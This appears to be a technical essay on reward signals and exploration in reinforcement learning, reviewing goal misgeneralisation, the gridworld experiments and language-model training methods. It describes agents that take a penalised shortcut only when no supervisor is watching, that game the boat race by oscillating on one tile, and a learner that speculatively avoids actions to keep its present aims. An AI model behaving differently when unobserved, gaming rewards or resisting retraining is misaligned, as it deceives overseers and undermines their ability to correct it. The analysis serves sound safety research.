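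A curriculum can also move the operating range backwards. Bora's saved policies didn't include the level the curriculum had reached, so each new stage of training restarted at an easier one. A speed curriculum that had reached 1.7 metres per second restarted at 1.0 and didn't advance for 2,000 iterations. During that time, the reward still favoured accurate walking at high speeds, but the policy received no commands to walk that fast.

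## Penalties and distinctions that training never triggers

While Bora's robot received only slow walking commands, Bora could have reversed the reward for following fast ones without changing the policy. More generally, any two reward functions that agree on every rollout train the same policy. That policy will still do something in a new situation, because a network produces an output for every input. Its behaviour there depends on the network, the algorithm and the training data, and not on which of the two rewards the designers chose.

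### A coin at the end of the level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues first demonstrated this problem experimentally in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). In one experiment, they trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game with automatically generated levels. The agent starts on the left and dodges enemies and obstacles, and its only reward is 10 points for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When the coin was placed at random reachable locations in the test levels, the trained agent still ran competently to the end and generally ignored the coin.

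The reward specified the goal correctly, but the coin was at the right-hand end of every training level, so a reward of 10 for reaching that end would have produced practically the same numbers. More exploration of those levels would not have distinguished the two rewards.

An agent that ignores the coin still runs into it often, so its success rate can look good. In *CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up study, the standard trained agent collected the coin in 59.13% of test levels and a baseline agent in 55.50%. The paper suggests that the trained agent's small lead may come from avoiding monsters and lava, since it didn't seek out the coin and kept moving right past it.

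Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in only 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. A batch of 100 episodes would then include at least one such level 87% of the time. If an agent that runs to the right hits a misplaced coin about half the time, as in the follow-up study, the reward in these levels varies about as much as a right-or-wrong reward can.

The training levels do not have to cover every position used in the test. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), which replicated the experiment, found that coins spread over the rightmost 20% of the training levels were enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. But the amount of variation needed depends on the task. In a maze where Langosco and colleagues placed cheese in the upper right corner, the agent kept relying on location until the region containing the cheese was quite large.

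A policy and a value network can generalise differently even when they are trained on the same reward and rollouts. Langosco and colleagues trained their agent with PPO, which uses both networks. The value network learned to favour the end wall, giving its highest values to positions next to it, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. The policy learned to move right. When the researchers made the wall permeable, the agent walked through it in all 114 cases where it reached the wall, although the predicted value was highest just before it.

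The two rewards don't have to agree exactly either. In another maze, the agent earned a reward for each chest it opened, and each chest used up a key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting. In test mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. It had hardly ever had surplus keys in training, so it had received almost no reward signal about whether to collect them.

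### Disasters that a learner forgets

When a penalty succeeds in stopping a behaviour, the behaviour no longer appears in the rollouts, so the learner stops receiving the penalty. A learner that stores a separate value for each state keeps its low estimate for a disastrous state, because later updates to other states don't change it. A neural network uses the same parameters for all states, so updates from ordinary situations can gradually erase what it learned about the disaster.

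*Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2016) studies how deep Q-networks can forget to avoid disasters. These networks estimate the total future reward of each action and choose the action with the highest estimate. They usually learn from a replay buffer, which stores recent experience. Suppose that the buffer holds 10,000 steps and that the current policy causes one disaster per 100,000 steps. About 90% of the time, the buffer contains no disaster, so a larger penalty for disasters has no effect on training. The policy can then drift back towards the disaster, cause it again and relearn to avoid it, and this cycle can repeat.

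The researchers built a small environment, Adventure Seeker, in which the cycle is easy to see. A player on a hill moves left or right and earns a reward equal to the current height, but going too far right makes the player fall off and ends the episode. Away from the edge, all the evidence favours moving right. The network quickly learned to stop in time, but with further training it collapsed to a policy of always moving right, and the player continued to fall off periodically.

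Their remedy, intrinsic fear, adds a second network that estimates the probability F(s) that a state s will lead to disaster within a fixed number of steps. Whenever a disaster occurs, the algorithm stores the states just before it in a separate buffer and never discards them. It trains the fear network on equal shares of these danger states and of safe states. The ordinary network then learns to predict

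r + max Q(s′, a′) − λF(s′),

where r is the reward just received, s′ is the next state, Q is the estimated future reward of an action a′ taken there, and λ sets the strength of the fear. The penalty now applies on the approach to a disaster, which the policy may still visit after it has stopped having the disaster itself.

On Adventure Seeker, all the agents with intrinsic fear stopped falling within 14 runs. In Cart-Pole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, some runs with a short warning period still failed often because the fear network reacted only in the last five moves, too late to save the pole. Replaying disasters more often without the fear network worked no better than the ordinary algorithm, which suggests that the graded warnings mattered as well as the stored examples.

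Agents with intrinsic fear scored higher than ordinary agents in all three Atari games tested, but they were not consistently safer. They lost fewer lives in Asteroids, while in Seaquest they lost lives about as often as ordinary agents. Lipton and colleagues suspect that the rewards in Seaquest gave the agent a strong incentive to trade lives for points.

A theorem guarantees that training with a fear term of strength λ lowers the average reward by at most λε, provided that rewards lie between 0 and 1, the fear network is accurate, and the best policy is in danger states at most a fraction ε of the time. Adventure Seeker used a strength of 40, so the guarantee is informative only if ε is below 2.5%, since the average reward can't fall by more than 1 anyway. The method also needs some disasters to learn from, so it can prevent repeats but not the first occurrence.

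### A penalty for half of the episodes

A penalty can also be missing from part of the data from the start. Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) built a set of small grid environments in *AI Safety Gridworlds* in which the learner receives an observed reward, while a hidden score measures what the designers want. In Absent Supervisor, the learner earns 50 points for reaching a goal and loses 1 per step. The short path crosses a tile with a 30-point penalty. The hidden score always includes this penalty, but the observed reward includes it only when a supervisor is present, which happens in half of the episodes. The learner can see whether the supervisor is there.

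Gallego (2026), in *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals*, gives the totals for each path. Without the penalty, the short path earns 47 and the detour 41. With it, the short path earns 17. Three simple policies therefore have these scores:

| Policy | Observed, with supervisor | Observed, without supervisor | Average observed | Average hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
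| Always the short path | 17 | 47 | 32 | 17 |
| Detour only under supervision | 41 | 47 | 44 | 29 |
| Always the detour | 41 | 41 | 41 | 41 |

The penalty gives the detour a 24-point advantage in supervised episodes. It has no effect in unsupervised episodes, where the points lost on each step give the short path a 6-point advantage. A perfect learner would therefore take the detour only when supervised, and this policy earns more observed reward than the safe one.

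Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, adapted the gridworlds for language models by presenting each grid as text. They first tested four models without any training on the task: GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5-mini and two versions of Qwen3-235B. In Absent Supervisor, the average observed rewards ranged from 14.81 to 28.09 and the hidden scores from 0.41 to 13.39. The paper describes this as specification gaming, which means exploiting flaws in a reward. But the models took the obvious route to the goal, and they can't have been responding to a flaw in the observed reward, because the prompts contained only the grid, the recent moves and the available actions, and didn't mention rewards.

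The difference between the two scores is a poor measure of exploitation because it is 15 points both for a policy that always takes the short path (32 − 17) and for one that takes it only when nobody is watching (44 − 29). The hidden score is more informative. The short path can never give a hidden score above 17, so a higher average means that the policy sometimes takes the detour.

Çağatan and Zhao then trained four Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on the observed reward. They used GRPO with groups of four rollouts and at most 50 moves per episode. The hidden score of the two smaller models stayed near zero. Two of the three runs with the 7-billion-parameter model reached an observed reward of about 25 and a hidden score of about 10. The 14-billion-parameter model reached an observed reward of about 40 and a hidden score of about 25, although its run stopped before it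 fully converged. If that model wasted no steps, these averages would fit a policy that takes the short path whenever the supervisor is absent and the detour in about two thirds of the supervised episodes. The model would then have been approaching the policy with the highest observed reward.

The paper attributes the unsafe behaviour to a failure of exploration, in which the models quickly find a route that earns a reward and settle on it before they discover the safe path. This is plausible for supervised episodes. If all four rollouts in a group cross the tile, they all lose 30, so the penalty has no influence until a rollout avoids the tile. If each rollout had a 1% chance of taking a detour, only about 4% of groups would include one.

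In unsupervised episodes, more exploration would only confirm that the short path earns more. This helps explain why the remedies failed, since none of them added the missing penalty to those episodes. Çağatan and Zhao tried GiGPO, an algorithm that compares individual actions taken from the same state, and got the same result. A prompt that encouraged the model to consider unexplored areas delayed the unsafe policy but didn't prevent it, and a record of the last 10 moves instead of 2 made no difference. A small bonus for random variation in the output left the behaviour unchanged, while a bonus ten times as large made the output incoherent.

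Gallego's method adds information in the range where the learner operates. A language model with fixed parameters plans its moves and receives a one-bit warning after every step rated dangerous by the hidden score, whether or not a supervisor is present. After several episodes, the model writes or revises a set of rules, which becomes part of its prompt. A rule can stay in the prompt after the warnings that led to it stop, so the model doesn't have to repeat a mistake to remember it, unless it deletes the rule.

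The evidence for this method in Absent Supervisor is weaker than the paper's text suggests. The text reports a hidden score of 41 for both models tested, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. The results table gives 41 for Gemini but a median of 25 for Claude, with a range of 17 to 41 over three runs. Gemini also had a median of 41 when it reflected on observed rewards alone, although one of those runs scored 17. In a separate test with Claude, false warnings on 20% of harmless steps lowered the hidden score from 41 to 17. The method also requires a person or system that can recognise danger in the unsupervised episodes and give the warnings. Gallego argues that recognising a dangerous action can be easier than stating the rule it breaks.

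### A tie in the boat race

In Boat Race, another of the gridworlds, the learner should sail clockwise around a small track. It earns 3 points each time it enters an arrow tile in the clockwise direction and loses 1 point per step. The hidden score is the number of clockwise moves minus the number of counter-clockwise ones. Leike and colleagues point out that moving back and forth on one arrow tile earns as much as sailing around the track.

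Stepping onto an arrow tile earns 3 − 1 = 2 points and stepping back loses 1, so going back and forth earns 1 point every two steps. Moving clockwise earns points at the same rate, since Gallego reports an observed reward of 10 for 20 clockwise moves. Either strategy can therefore earn about 25 points over the 50 steps that Çağatan and Zhao allow. Their listed maximum of about 50 appears to be for the 100-step episodes of the original environment.

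Their results fit this calculation. Without training on the task, Qwen3-235B-Thinking sailed around the track and got an observed reward of 24.07 and a hidden score of 48.42. After training, the models with 7 and 14 billion parameters moved back and forth on one tile and got an observed reward of about 22 and a hidden score of about 0.

Completing laps earns no more observed reward than oscillating. If a model did complete a lap, that rollout would earn about as much as the others in its group and receive an advantage near zero. A lap with a few wasted moves would earn less than steady oscillation and become less likely. Çağatan and Zhao again attribute the outcome to exploration, saying that the models never sampled the better policy of completing laps, but sampling it would not have taught the models to prefer it. They also blame GRPO for scoring whole episodes instead of single steps,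 but the two strategies earn the same rewards step by step too.

Training on such a reward can still produce reward hacking in the sense of Skalse and colleagues. Before any training on the task, GPT-5-mini had an observed reward of 9.43 and a hidden score of 12.66. Switching from its behaviour to that of the trained Qwen2.5 models would raise the observed reward and lower the hidden score. However, training did not make the Qwen2.5 models worse than they had been. The 7-billion-parameter model had a hidden score of −23.08 before training, when it could hardly play the game.

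Information from outside the reward helped. When Çağatan and Zhao told Qwen3-235B-Instruct that its objective was to complete laps, its hidden score rose from −9.06 to 21.96. Qwen3-235B-Thinking did not need this instruction and apparently inferred the track's purpose from the grid.

Their diagnosis of poor exploration fits Island Navigation, a different gridworld, much better. The learner should reach a goal without entering the water, and the observed reward matches the hidden score. Reaching the goal earns about 45. Entering the water ends the episode, so the learner loses less reward that way than by wandering for 50 steps, and most of the trained models learned to head for the water. The reward clearly favours the goal, and one run with the largest model did find it.

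### What a policy learns to pursue

In CoinRun, reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level earned the same reward. Earning reward coincided with both, so one can also ask whether a trained policy will pursue reward for its own sake. Turner (2022) argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that it generally won't. The argument covers learners trained with policy gradients and without a learned model of their environment.

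In Turner's example, a person presses a button to reward a robot after seeing it put trash in a bin. Each reward strengthens whatever led to that action, such as recognising trash and picking it up. The robot may later learn that the button produces the reward, but it has never pressed the button itself, so training has never strengthened a tendency to do so. In Turner's view, reward shapes a policy through the episodes it scores and doesn't describe the policy's goal. Theorems that guarantee a reward-maximising policy don't apply here, because they assume that the learner tries everything, including pressing the button.

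Turner argues that selecting policies for high reward need not produce policies that seek reward, because training selects equally strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If the goal is the only red object in the environment, selecting for reward also selects for reaching red objects.

The covariance identity implies the narrow part of this argument, that a reward for pressing the button has no effect while no rollout includes a press. It doesn't imply the broader prediction that a trained policy won't mainly seek reward. If reward and clean floors coincide in every training episode, the updates are compatible with a policy that pursues either.

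Much of the disagreement in the replies to Turner's essay is about whether reward and task completion actually coincide. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, argues that a system with a sophisticated understanding of the world will earn more reward by choosing actions it expects to be rewarded than by trying to complete the task, so gradient descent should favour the first approach. Pursuing the task would earn as much reward only if reward matched task completion perfectly in practice, which Christiano considers an extremely strong condition. Lukas Finnveden gives the example of training on human ratings, where a model can almost always do slightly better by working out which action will get the highest rating. In that case, reward and task completion differ within the range where the model operates, and training acts on the difference.

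Steve Byrnes replies that small differences in reward may not determine a learner's goals. Early in training, reward and task completion may be so closely correlated that the learner comes to favour the task. If it is capable enough to understand its situation, it may then avoid exploring actions that would change this preference. Other features of the algorithm, such as a penalty on complex solutions, could also outweigh a slightly higher reward. Byrnes would therefore weaken Turner's claim to say that a learner won't necessarily try to maximise reward. Richard Ngo also considers Turner's claim too strong, but agrees that incomplete exploration may leave a learner with goals other than reward.

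Jacob Cannell raises a different objection. A learner that can predict the consequences of its actions may choose an action it has never taken because it predicts a high reward. Turner answers that such a learner could also predict how the reward would change its later behaviour, and avoid the action to protect its present aims. People sometimes refuse to try an addictive drug for similar reasons.

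Cannell's objection matters for language models even when engineers train them with policy gradients. Turner acknowledges not having analysed models trained first on text and then by reinforcement. The text may describe reward buttons, supervisors and penalties, and the expectations a model forms from it before its first rollout can influence which actions it samples. The model may therefore press the button at its first opportunity, or avoid a disaster for which it has never been penalised.

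## Exploration: bringing the learner to the signal

A learner that has read about a reward may go straight to it, but most have to find it by trial and error. How long this takes depends heavily on where each attempt starts.

A random policy opens the ten-step lock once in 1,024 attempts, so only 0.8% of groups of eight rollouts contain a success. If every rollout starts with the first seven steps already done, and the policy, reward and algorithm stay the same, three right actions open the lock. The chance of success rises to 1 in 8, and 66% of groups contain both successes and failures.

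Once the learner has practised the last three steps, it can start further back. If it gets each of those steps right 90% of the time and starts six steps from the end, it succeeds in about 9% of attempts, and 53% of groups are mixed. Moving the start back gradually keeps the reward informative all the way to the first step. Each step added to the lock then requires a little more practice, whereas it doubles the attempts per success for a random policy that always starts at the beginning. Such a policy needs about a million attempts per success on a lock with twenty steps.

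Extra randomness can't help the random policy, which is already as random as possible, but it helps a policy that favours wrong actions. A policy with a 10% chance of choosing the right action at each step opens the lock once in ten billion attempts on average. Adding randomness raises this rate towards one in 1,024, the rate at even odds. But it also lowers the success rate of a policy that is right 90% of the time from 35% towards 0.1%.

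### Bonuses for randomness

An entropy bonus rewards the policy for being random. At each step it adds τH to the reward, where τ is a weight and

H = −Σ π(a) log π(a)

measures how evenly the policy spreads its probability over the actions a. For two actions, H is 0.69 at even odds and 0.33 at odds of nine to one. The bonus produces a gradient even when every task reward is zero, but that gradient points towards even odds and contains no information about the goal.

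An entropy bonus can still be useful. In *Understanding the Impact of Entropy on Policy Optimization*, Ahmed, Le Roux and colleagues (2019) trained policies on a small grid with a lower reward in one corner and a higher one in another. They used exact gradients, so sampling played no part. Without the bonus, about 25% of random starting policies ended up at the lower reward. With a bonus that shrank over time, none did. The objective was almost flat around the poor policy, and the bonus created directions in which the policy could improve. The size of this effect varied between environments. An exact gradient also includes the effect of visits too rare to appear in a sample, so the experiment doesn't show that the bonus helps a learner find a reward it has never received.

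The evidence for language models is discouraging. *POPE* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026) tested training methods on mathematics problems that the model Qwen3-4B-Instruct had failed 128 times each. Ordinary training eventually produced successes on about 6% of them. Adding an entropy bonus left this share about the same, while the randomness of the model's word choices grew out of control. Allowing larger updates on rare successes had a similar effect. Long solutions are easy to spoil because an error can occur at any token. If each token had a 1% chance of an irreparable error, a 1,000-token solution would avoid such errors about once in 23,000 attempts.

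Qu and colleagues also tried rewarding the model for the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, which is 1 − (1 − p)^k if each attempt succeeds with probability p. The algorithm has to estimate this chance from samples, and the estimate is zero for any k when no sample contains a success. The reward therefore doesn't help the model find a first success, even though the true chance rises k times as fast as p near p = 0. Larger values of k made the results worse.

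### Bonuses for novelty

A novelty bonus rewards the learner for reaching states it has seldom visited. A common bonus is 1/√n for a state visited n times. After 1,024 random attempts at the lock, about 512 have got past the first step and 32 past the fifth, so the bonus is 0.04 for passing the first and 0.18 for passing the fifth. Among attempts that get no reward from the lock, those that get further now receive more. Novelty is a good guide here because only right actions lead to new states. It is less useful in a large building, where most unvisited rooms are not on the way to the exit.

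*Go-Explore* (2019) describes two further weaknesses, derailment and detachment. Derailment happens when a learner tries to return to a promising state to explore further, but the randomness it uses for exploring prevents it from getting there. If the way back takes 100 actions and each has a 5% chance of ending the attempt, the learner arrives 0.6% of the time. Detachment means that the learner loses track of a promising area. Repeated visits use up the bonus along the first part of a route, so the learner may stop taking that route before it has explored the far end.

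In *First return, then explore*, Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2020) rewarded a simulated robot arm only for picking up an object and putting it on a particular shelf. Ordinary PPO training found no reward in a billion frames. Neither did a learner that also received bonuses for novelty and for touching the object. The second learner never learned to grasp reliably, so it could not reach most of the states that require a firm grip.

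In language-model training, a model can learn to pursue the exploration bonus instead of the task. *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* (2025) rewards a model for giving answers that differ from one another, and notes that on hard problems variety is much easier to achieve than correctness. It therefore caps the bonus and gives it only for correct answers. This prevents the model from earning the bonus with varied wrong answers, but it also means that a group of wrong answers still receives no reward, so the bonus is missing on the problems the model has yet to solve.

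### Returning to stored states

Ecoffet and colleagues avoid derailment by having the learner return to a known state before it starts exploring. Their algorithm, Go-Explore, keeps an archive of the states it has reached and the best sequence of actions leading to each. It picks a state from the archive, goes back to it without added randomness, then acts randomly from there and stores any new states it finds. A video game has too many states to store individually, so the algorithm shrinks each screen image to a coarse greyscale picture and treats states with the same picture as one.

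Suppose an explorer on the lock always returns to the furthest step it has reached and then acts randomly until it makes a mistake. It opens the lock after 11 attempts on average, compared with 1,024 for a random policy that starts from the beginning. It needs no reward along the way, but it must be able to tell which step it has reached.

The best-known results are from Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall, two Atari games in which rewards are rare:

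| Player | Montezuma's Revenge | Pitfall |
|---|---|---|
| Average human | 4,753 | 6,463 |
| Best earlier algorithm | 11,618 | 0 |
| Go-Explore | 43,791 | 6,954 |
| Go-Explore with game knowledge, returning by its own play | 97,728 | 20,093 |
| Go-Explore with game knowledge, restoring saved states | 1,731,645 | 102,571 |

The highest score on Montezuma's Revenge exceeded the human world record of 1.2 million. In the runs with "game knowledge", the researchers specified which features the algorithm used to distinguish states, such as the room, the player's position and the keys in hand. The gap between the third and fifth rows shows how much this choice matters. The algorithm fails to record real progress if it merges too many states, and it fills the archive with trivial variations if it merges too few.

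The method also needs a way to return to states it has already reached. In most of the experiments, Ecoffet and colleagues restored a saved state of the simulator, which is impossible for a physical robot. A policy can learn to return by itself, but less efficiently. The stored action sequences work only if the game responds in exactly the same way each time, so the researchers used them as demonstrations to train a policy on a version of the game with random disturbances. They adapted an existing algorithm that starts the learner near the end of a demonstration and moves the start backwards, as in the lock example. On the robot task, Go-Explore found solutions for all four shelves with a fiftieth of the frames that the novelty-bonus learner had used, and the final policies succeeded in 99% of trials.

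### Four methods that stayed at zero

A language model can also start from a stored state, because any partial answer can serve as one, but the partial answers have to be chosen. In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) used a puzzle to test whether methods that evaluate partial answers can help a model learn when it never succeeds. The model receives a list of the connections in a star-shaped graph, with several branches extending from a central node. It must write the path from the centre to a given node at the end of a branch, and it earns 1 for the correct path and 0 for anything else.

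The hard version had ten branches of length ten. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small language model, never solved it. Prakash and Buvanesh trained the model with four methods:

- Dr. GRPO, the variant of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, used only the reward for the final answer.
- VinePPO scored each step of an answer by how much it changed the chance of success.
- Rewarding Progress did the same but estimated the chance of success with another policy, called the prover.
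- Best-of-N-aware finetuning rewarded the model for getting at least one of N answers right, in the hope of more varied attempts.

All four methods ended with a success rate of zero. The two that score steps took about five times as long per iteration, so the researchers trained them for about five times as long, but their success rate stayed at zero. All four methods worked on an easy version with three branches of length three, which the untrained model solved about 20% of the time. VinePPO needed fewer iterations than Dr. GRPO on this version, so the failures on the hard version aren't simply due to faulty code.

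Rewards for individual steps, often called dense because they are supposed to provide feedback throughout an answer, can still provide almost none when success is rare. VinePPO estimates the value of a partial answer by having the model complete it three times and averaging the rewards. A step's advantage is the value after the step minus the value before it, so it is zero if all six completions fail, three from each point. If a completion succeeds once in 10,000 times from either point, only about one step in 1,700 receives any feedback. The method helps where partial progress makes success much more likely. One in 128 random attempts at the lock gets through seven steps, and three completions from there include a success about a third of the time. On the hard graphs, however, no completion succeeded.

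Rewarding Progress had the same problem with its standard prover, which takes the best of four attempts by the starting model. Prakash and Buvanesh then tried two provers that could solve about 65% and 85% of the hard graphs. About half of the steps received nonzero advantages with the first prover and about 60% with the second, but the model still solved nothing. Its answers often degenerated into repeated characters or words. The researchers suspect that the provers were too unlike the model in training. A step that helps a capable prover may be useless to a model that can't continue from it, so the reward can vary without helping the model improve.

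Best-of-N-aware finetuning failed in a different way. When failure is almost certain, the method gives wrong answers very large negative weights, which drove the model towards repeating the same characters. A strong penalty for moving away from the starting model kept training stable but didn't produce a success.

### Easier graphs

Prakash and Buvanesh then changed only the training data. They mixed the hard graphs with an equal number of graphs with five branches of length five, and a model trained with ordinary Dr. GRPO learned to solve the hard ones. This model served as the 85% prover. The other prover had trained only on the five-branch graphs, so most of the skill carried over without training on the hard graphs.

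Other easy graphs didn't help. With two branches of length five, the model learned to check two branches and then answer, which rarely works when there are ten. With five branches of length two, it learned to look up the answer in the list of connections and never learned to backtrack. In both runs the average reward levelled off at about 0.5, because the model solved the easy half of the data and none of the hard half. To a developer who watched only the average, the reward would have looked informative.

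The right difficulty is hard to guess in advance, but the researchers didn't have to guess it. A mixture of the hard graphs and all three easier types also worked, and the training reward reached 1.0. This is strong evidence that the obstacle on this task was a lack of successes, not the algorithm. But it comes from one small model and one kind of puzzle, and all the graphs can be solved the same way, by following a branch to its end and, if it is the wrong one, going back to try the next.

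### Starting from part of a solution

Qu and colleagues got the opposite result with mathematics, where adding easy problems made training on hard ones less effective. Their method, POPE, adds the beginning of a human-written solution to the prompt and instructs the model to continue from there. For each hard problem, they look for the shortest beginning from which the untrained model succeeds at least once. Half of the hard prompts in training include such a beginning. The model learns only from its own continuations, which earn a reward if the final answer is correct, so it never has to imitate the human text.

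The table shows success rates on the hard problems without any help in the prompt, first for a single attempt and then for at least one success in 16 attempts. Before training, these rates were 0.6% and 7.4%.

| Training data | Without partial solutions | With partial solutions |
|---|---|---|
| 256 hard problems | 13.6% / 32.9% | 15.5% / 42.5% |
| 256 hard and 256 easy problems | 8.2% / 23.8% | 14.3% / 38.9% |
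| 256 hard and 1,000 easy problems | 2.2% / 25.1% | 14.0% / 36.4% |

Qu and colleagues attribute the harm from easy problems to ray interference, in which on-policy training tends to keep improving where it already earns reward at the expense of everything else. A small experiment with one hard and one easy problem helps reconcile their result with that of Prakash and Buvanesh. A closely related easy problem slightly sped up learning on the hard one, while an unrelated easy problem of similar difficulty slowed it severely. The star graphs are all closely related, unlike the problems in a broad mathematics collection. The mathematics problems also weren't completely out of reach. At a success rate of 0.6%, up to about 5% of groups of eight contain a success, which gave ordinary training some learning signal that interference could disrupt.

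Practice with a partial solution can also help a model when the solution is absent. Qu and colleagues suggest that the model learns to finish from certain intermediate points, so afterwards it only has to reach one of them. Reasoning models often go back over earlier steps, so rollouts that start from a partial solution also pass through points that the model could reach alone. To test this explanation, the researchers told the model not to repeat or rework anything in the partial solution. The model became better at problems with a partial solution and worse at the same problems without one, as the explanation predicts.

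Training the model to imitate full human solutions gave a success rate of 2.0%, far below ordinary reinforcement learning on the same problems. Demonstrations had worked well in Razin, Zhou and colleagues' earlier study of vanishing gradients, but human solutions differ greatly in style from this model's long reasoning, and copying them disrupted what it could already do.

### Making the question easier

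Partial solutions aren't always available. *Cog-DRIFT* (Chen, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) needs only the final answer, which it uses to rewrite the question. A problem first appears with four possible answers, then with ten, then with part of the answer filled in (for 101, a hint such as "1__"), and finally in its original form. The problem moves to the next format when the model gets at least half of its attempts right. In every format, the model has to write out the answer and can't just name an option.

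The researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct and Llama3.2-3B-Instruct on problems that the Qwen model had failed 64 times each. Accuracy on hard problems in their original form rose from zero to 10.11% for Qwen and 8.64% for Llama, compared with 6.37% and zero under ordinary GRPO. Average scores on six benchmarks, five of them unrelated to the training problems, were 4.72 percentage points higher for Qwen and 3.23 points higher for Llama than with the next-best method.

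Multiple choice makes rewards vary, but much of the variation is luck. If a model guesses among four options eight times, it will get a mix of right and wrong answers 90% of the time. Before training, the Qwen model got 33.8% of the four-option questions right. If it guessed at random whenever it couldn't work out the answer, about two thirds of its correct answers were lucky. This may explain why, in a separate experiment, the model learned more from formats that left less room for guessing. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned it on its own correct answers in a single format and then tested it on the original questions. It solved 11.1% after training with four options, 15.5% with ten and 18.9% with partly filled-in answers. The test used the same problems as the training, so some of the improvement could be memorised answers.

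### Revising a failed attempt

Guo, Han and colleagues (2026), in *LatentRevise*, use the known answer to repair the model's own mistakes. They take a failed rollout, keep its first 80% as a prefix r and call the rest the continuation c. A language model represents each token as a vector. The method leaves the model unchanged and adjusts the vectors of the prefix, in ten steps, so as to lower

log P(c | r) − α log P(answer | r) − β log P(original text of r).

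The first term makes the failed continuation less likely, the second makes the correct answer more likely, and the third keeps the prefix close to normal language. The model then writes a new continuation from the adjusted prefix. If it ends in the correct answer, the method converts the vectors back into ordinary tokens and adds the result to the group of failures, so the failures can be compared with a success.

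This procedure could easily encode the answer in the prefix in a form that only the model can decode. Guo and colleagues therefore require each adjusted vector to be a weighted average of the vectors of real tokens. When they removed this restriction, the trained model solved 26.1% of test problems within 32 attempts, compared with 46.7% for the untrained model. Even with the restriction, the method checks only the final answer, so an accepted solution may contain bad reasoning.

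This method produced at least one correct solution for about 40% of the prompts on which the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct had always failed. After training on such prompts, the model solved 53.5% of problems from four mathematics benchmarks within 32 attempts, compared with 44.8% after ordinary GRPO and 50.7% after GRPO with twice as many rollouts. In a single attempt, it solved 18.1%, compared with 14.7% and 17.7%. The improvement over doubling the rollouts is small, and two of the four benchmarks have only 30 problems each, but the method added 24% to the training time of ordinary GRPO, while doubling the rollouts added 66%.

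### Starting from a mistake

When a model nearly always succeeds, it produces too few failures to compare with its successes. Kim and colleagues' failure-prefix conditioning starts the model partway through one of its rare wrong solutions. Finding the point from which the model recovers half the time takes a lot of computation, but cutting each wrong solution at half its length worked almost as well, with an average accuracy of 44.3% compared with 44.5%.

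The training mainly taught the model to recover from a wrong start. When the researchers gave the original model the first 30% of a wrong solution, its accuracy on a set of 131 questions fell from 50.3% to 38.3%, while the trained model's fell from 53.4% to 46.9%. But the trained model gained less from the first 30% of a correct solution, rising to 65.5% compared with 70.3% for the original, apparently because practice on wrong starts had made it too ready to abandon correct ones.

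Wrong solutions also go out of date as the policy changes. More training on the same set brought no improvement, but training on a new set generated by the improved model raised the average to 45.0%.

### What the methods need from outside

These methods differ in how much they require beyond a reward and a policy:

| Method | Additional requirement |
|---|---|
| Entropy bonus | None |
| Novelty bonus | A way to tell which states are new |
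| Go-Explore | The same, and a way to return to earlier states |
| Mixing in easier problems | Related problems that the model sometimes solves |
| POPE | A written solution to at least part of each problem |
| Cog-DRIFT | The correct answer, and a model to rewrite the question |
| LatentRevise | The correct answer, and access to the model's internal vectors |
| Failure-prefix conditioning | Some wrong solutions by the model itself |

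All the language-model experiments used an answer key to score rollouts. Cog-DRIFT and LatentRevise also use the answer to construct what the model trains on, so they need it in advance. They would not work for a task such as writing a useful program, where success can be tested but nobody has a correct answer to start from. Failure-prefix conditioning and easier problems would still be possible for such a task.

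### When exploration reaches a flaw in the proxy

Exploration is risky when the proxy is wrong in places the policy has not yet visited. Suppose the sensor on the lock has a fault and gives 5 points when the learner gets eight steps right and the ninth wrong. A random policy that starts from the first step does this once in 512 attempts, so about 1.6% of groups of eight attempts include one. If rollouts start three steps from the end, the chance rises to 1 in 4, and 90% of groups include one. The learner will probably find the fault before it opens the lock, and the fault gives more reward than opening the lock does, so moving the start makes the reward harmful as well as informative.

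Wrong answer keys pose this danger in practice. Chen and colleagues began with 8,922 problems that the model had always failed. They had GPT-5.4, a much stronger model, solve each one three times and kept only the 958 for which its majority answer matched the key. Some of the rejected problems may have been too hard for GPT-5.4, but others were incomplete, referred to missing figures or had wrong answers in the key. In ordinary training, a wrong key does little harm as long as the model never produces the answer it gives. But Cog-DRIFT lists that answer among the options, and LatentRevise pushes the model towards it.

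Llama's accuracy on MATH-500 was 24.2% after training on all the problems and 32.2% after training on only the 958 left after cleaning, about a ninth as many. Qwen's accuracy was 82.2% and 81.6% under the same two conditions. Wrong answer keys therefore seem to have hurt Llama but barely affected Qwen. A problem that a model always fails is more likely than others to have a wrong key, so methods that concentrate on such problems need the most carefully checked keys.

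Exploration can also lead a policy away from a flaw. *SAGE* (2025) trains a model to rewrite search queries and rewards it for the quality of the search results. Modern search systems do well with the original query, so the model quickly learned to copy it and stopped looking for anything better. A penalty for copying and a prompt that encouraged alternatives pushed it to explore again. But the designers could add this penalty only because they already knew about the shortcut. Encouragement to explore had failed on its own in Çağatan and Zhao's gridworlds, where the unsafe shortcut did earn more reward.

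One reply to the objection is that exploration exposes errors in the reward while people can still correct them. A flaw that has no effect today may take effect later, once the policy has improved enough to reach it on its own, and it is better to find the flaw in a simulator than after deployment. This reply holds only if someone examines what the explorer finds and can fix the reward.

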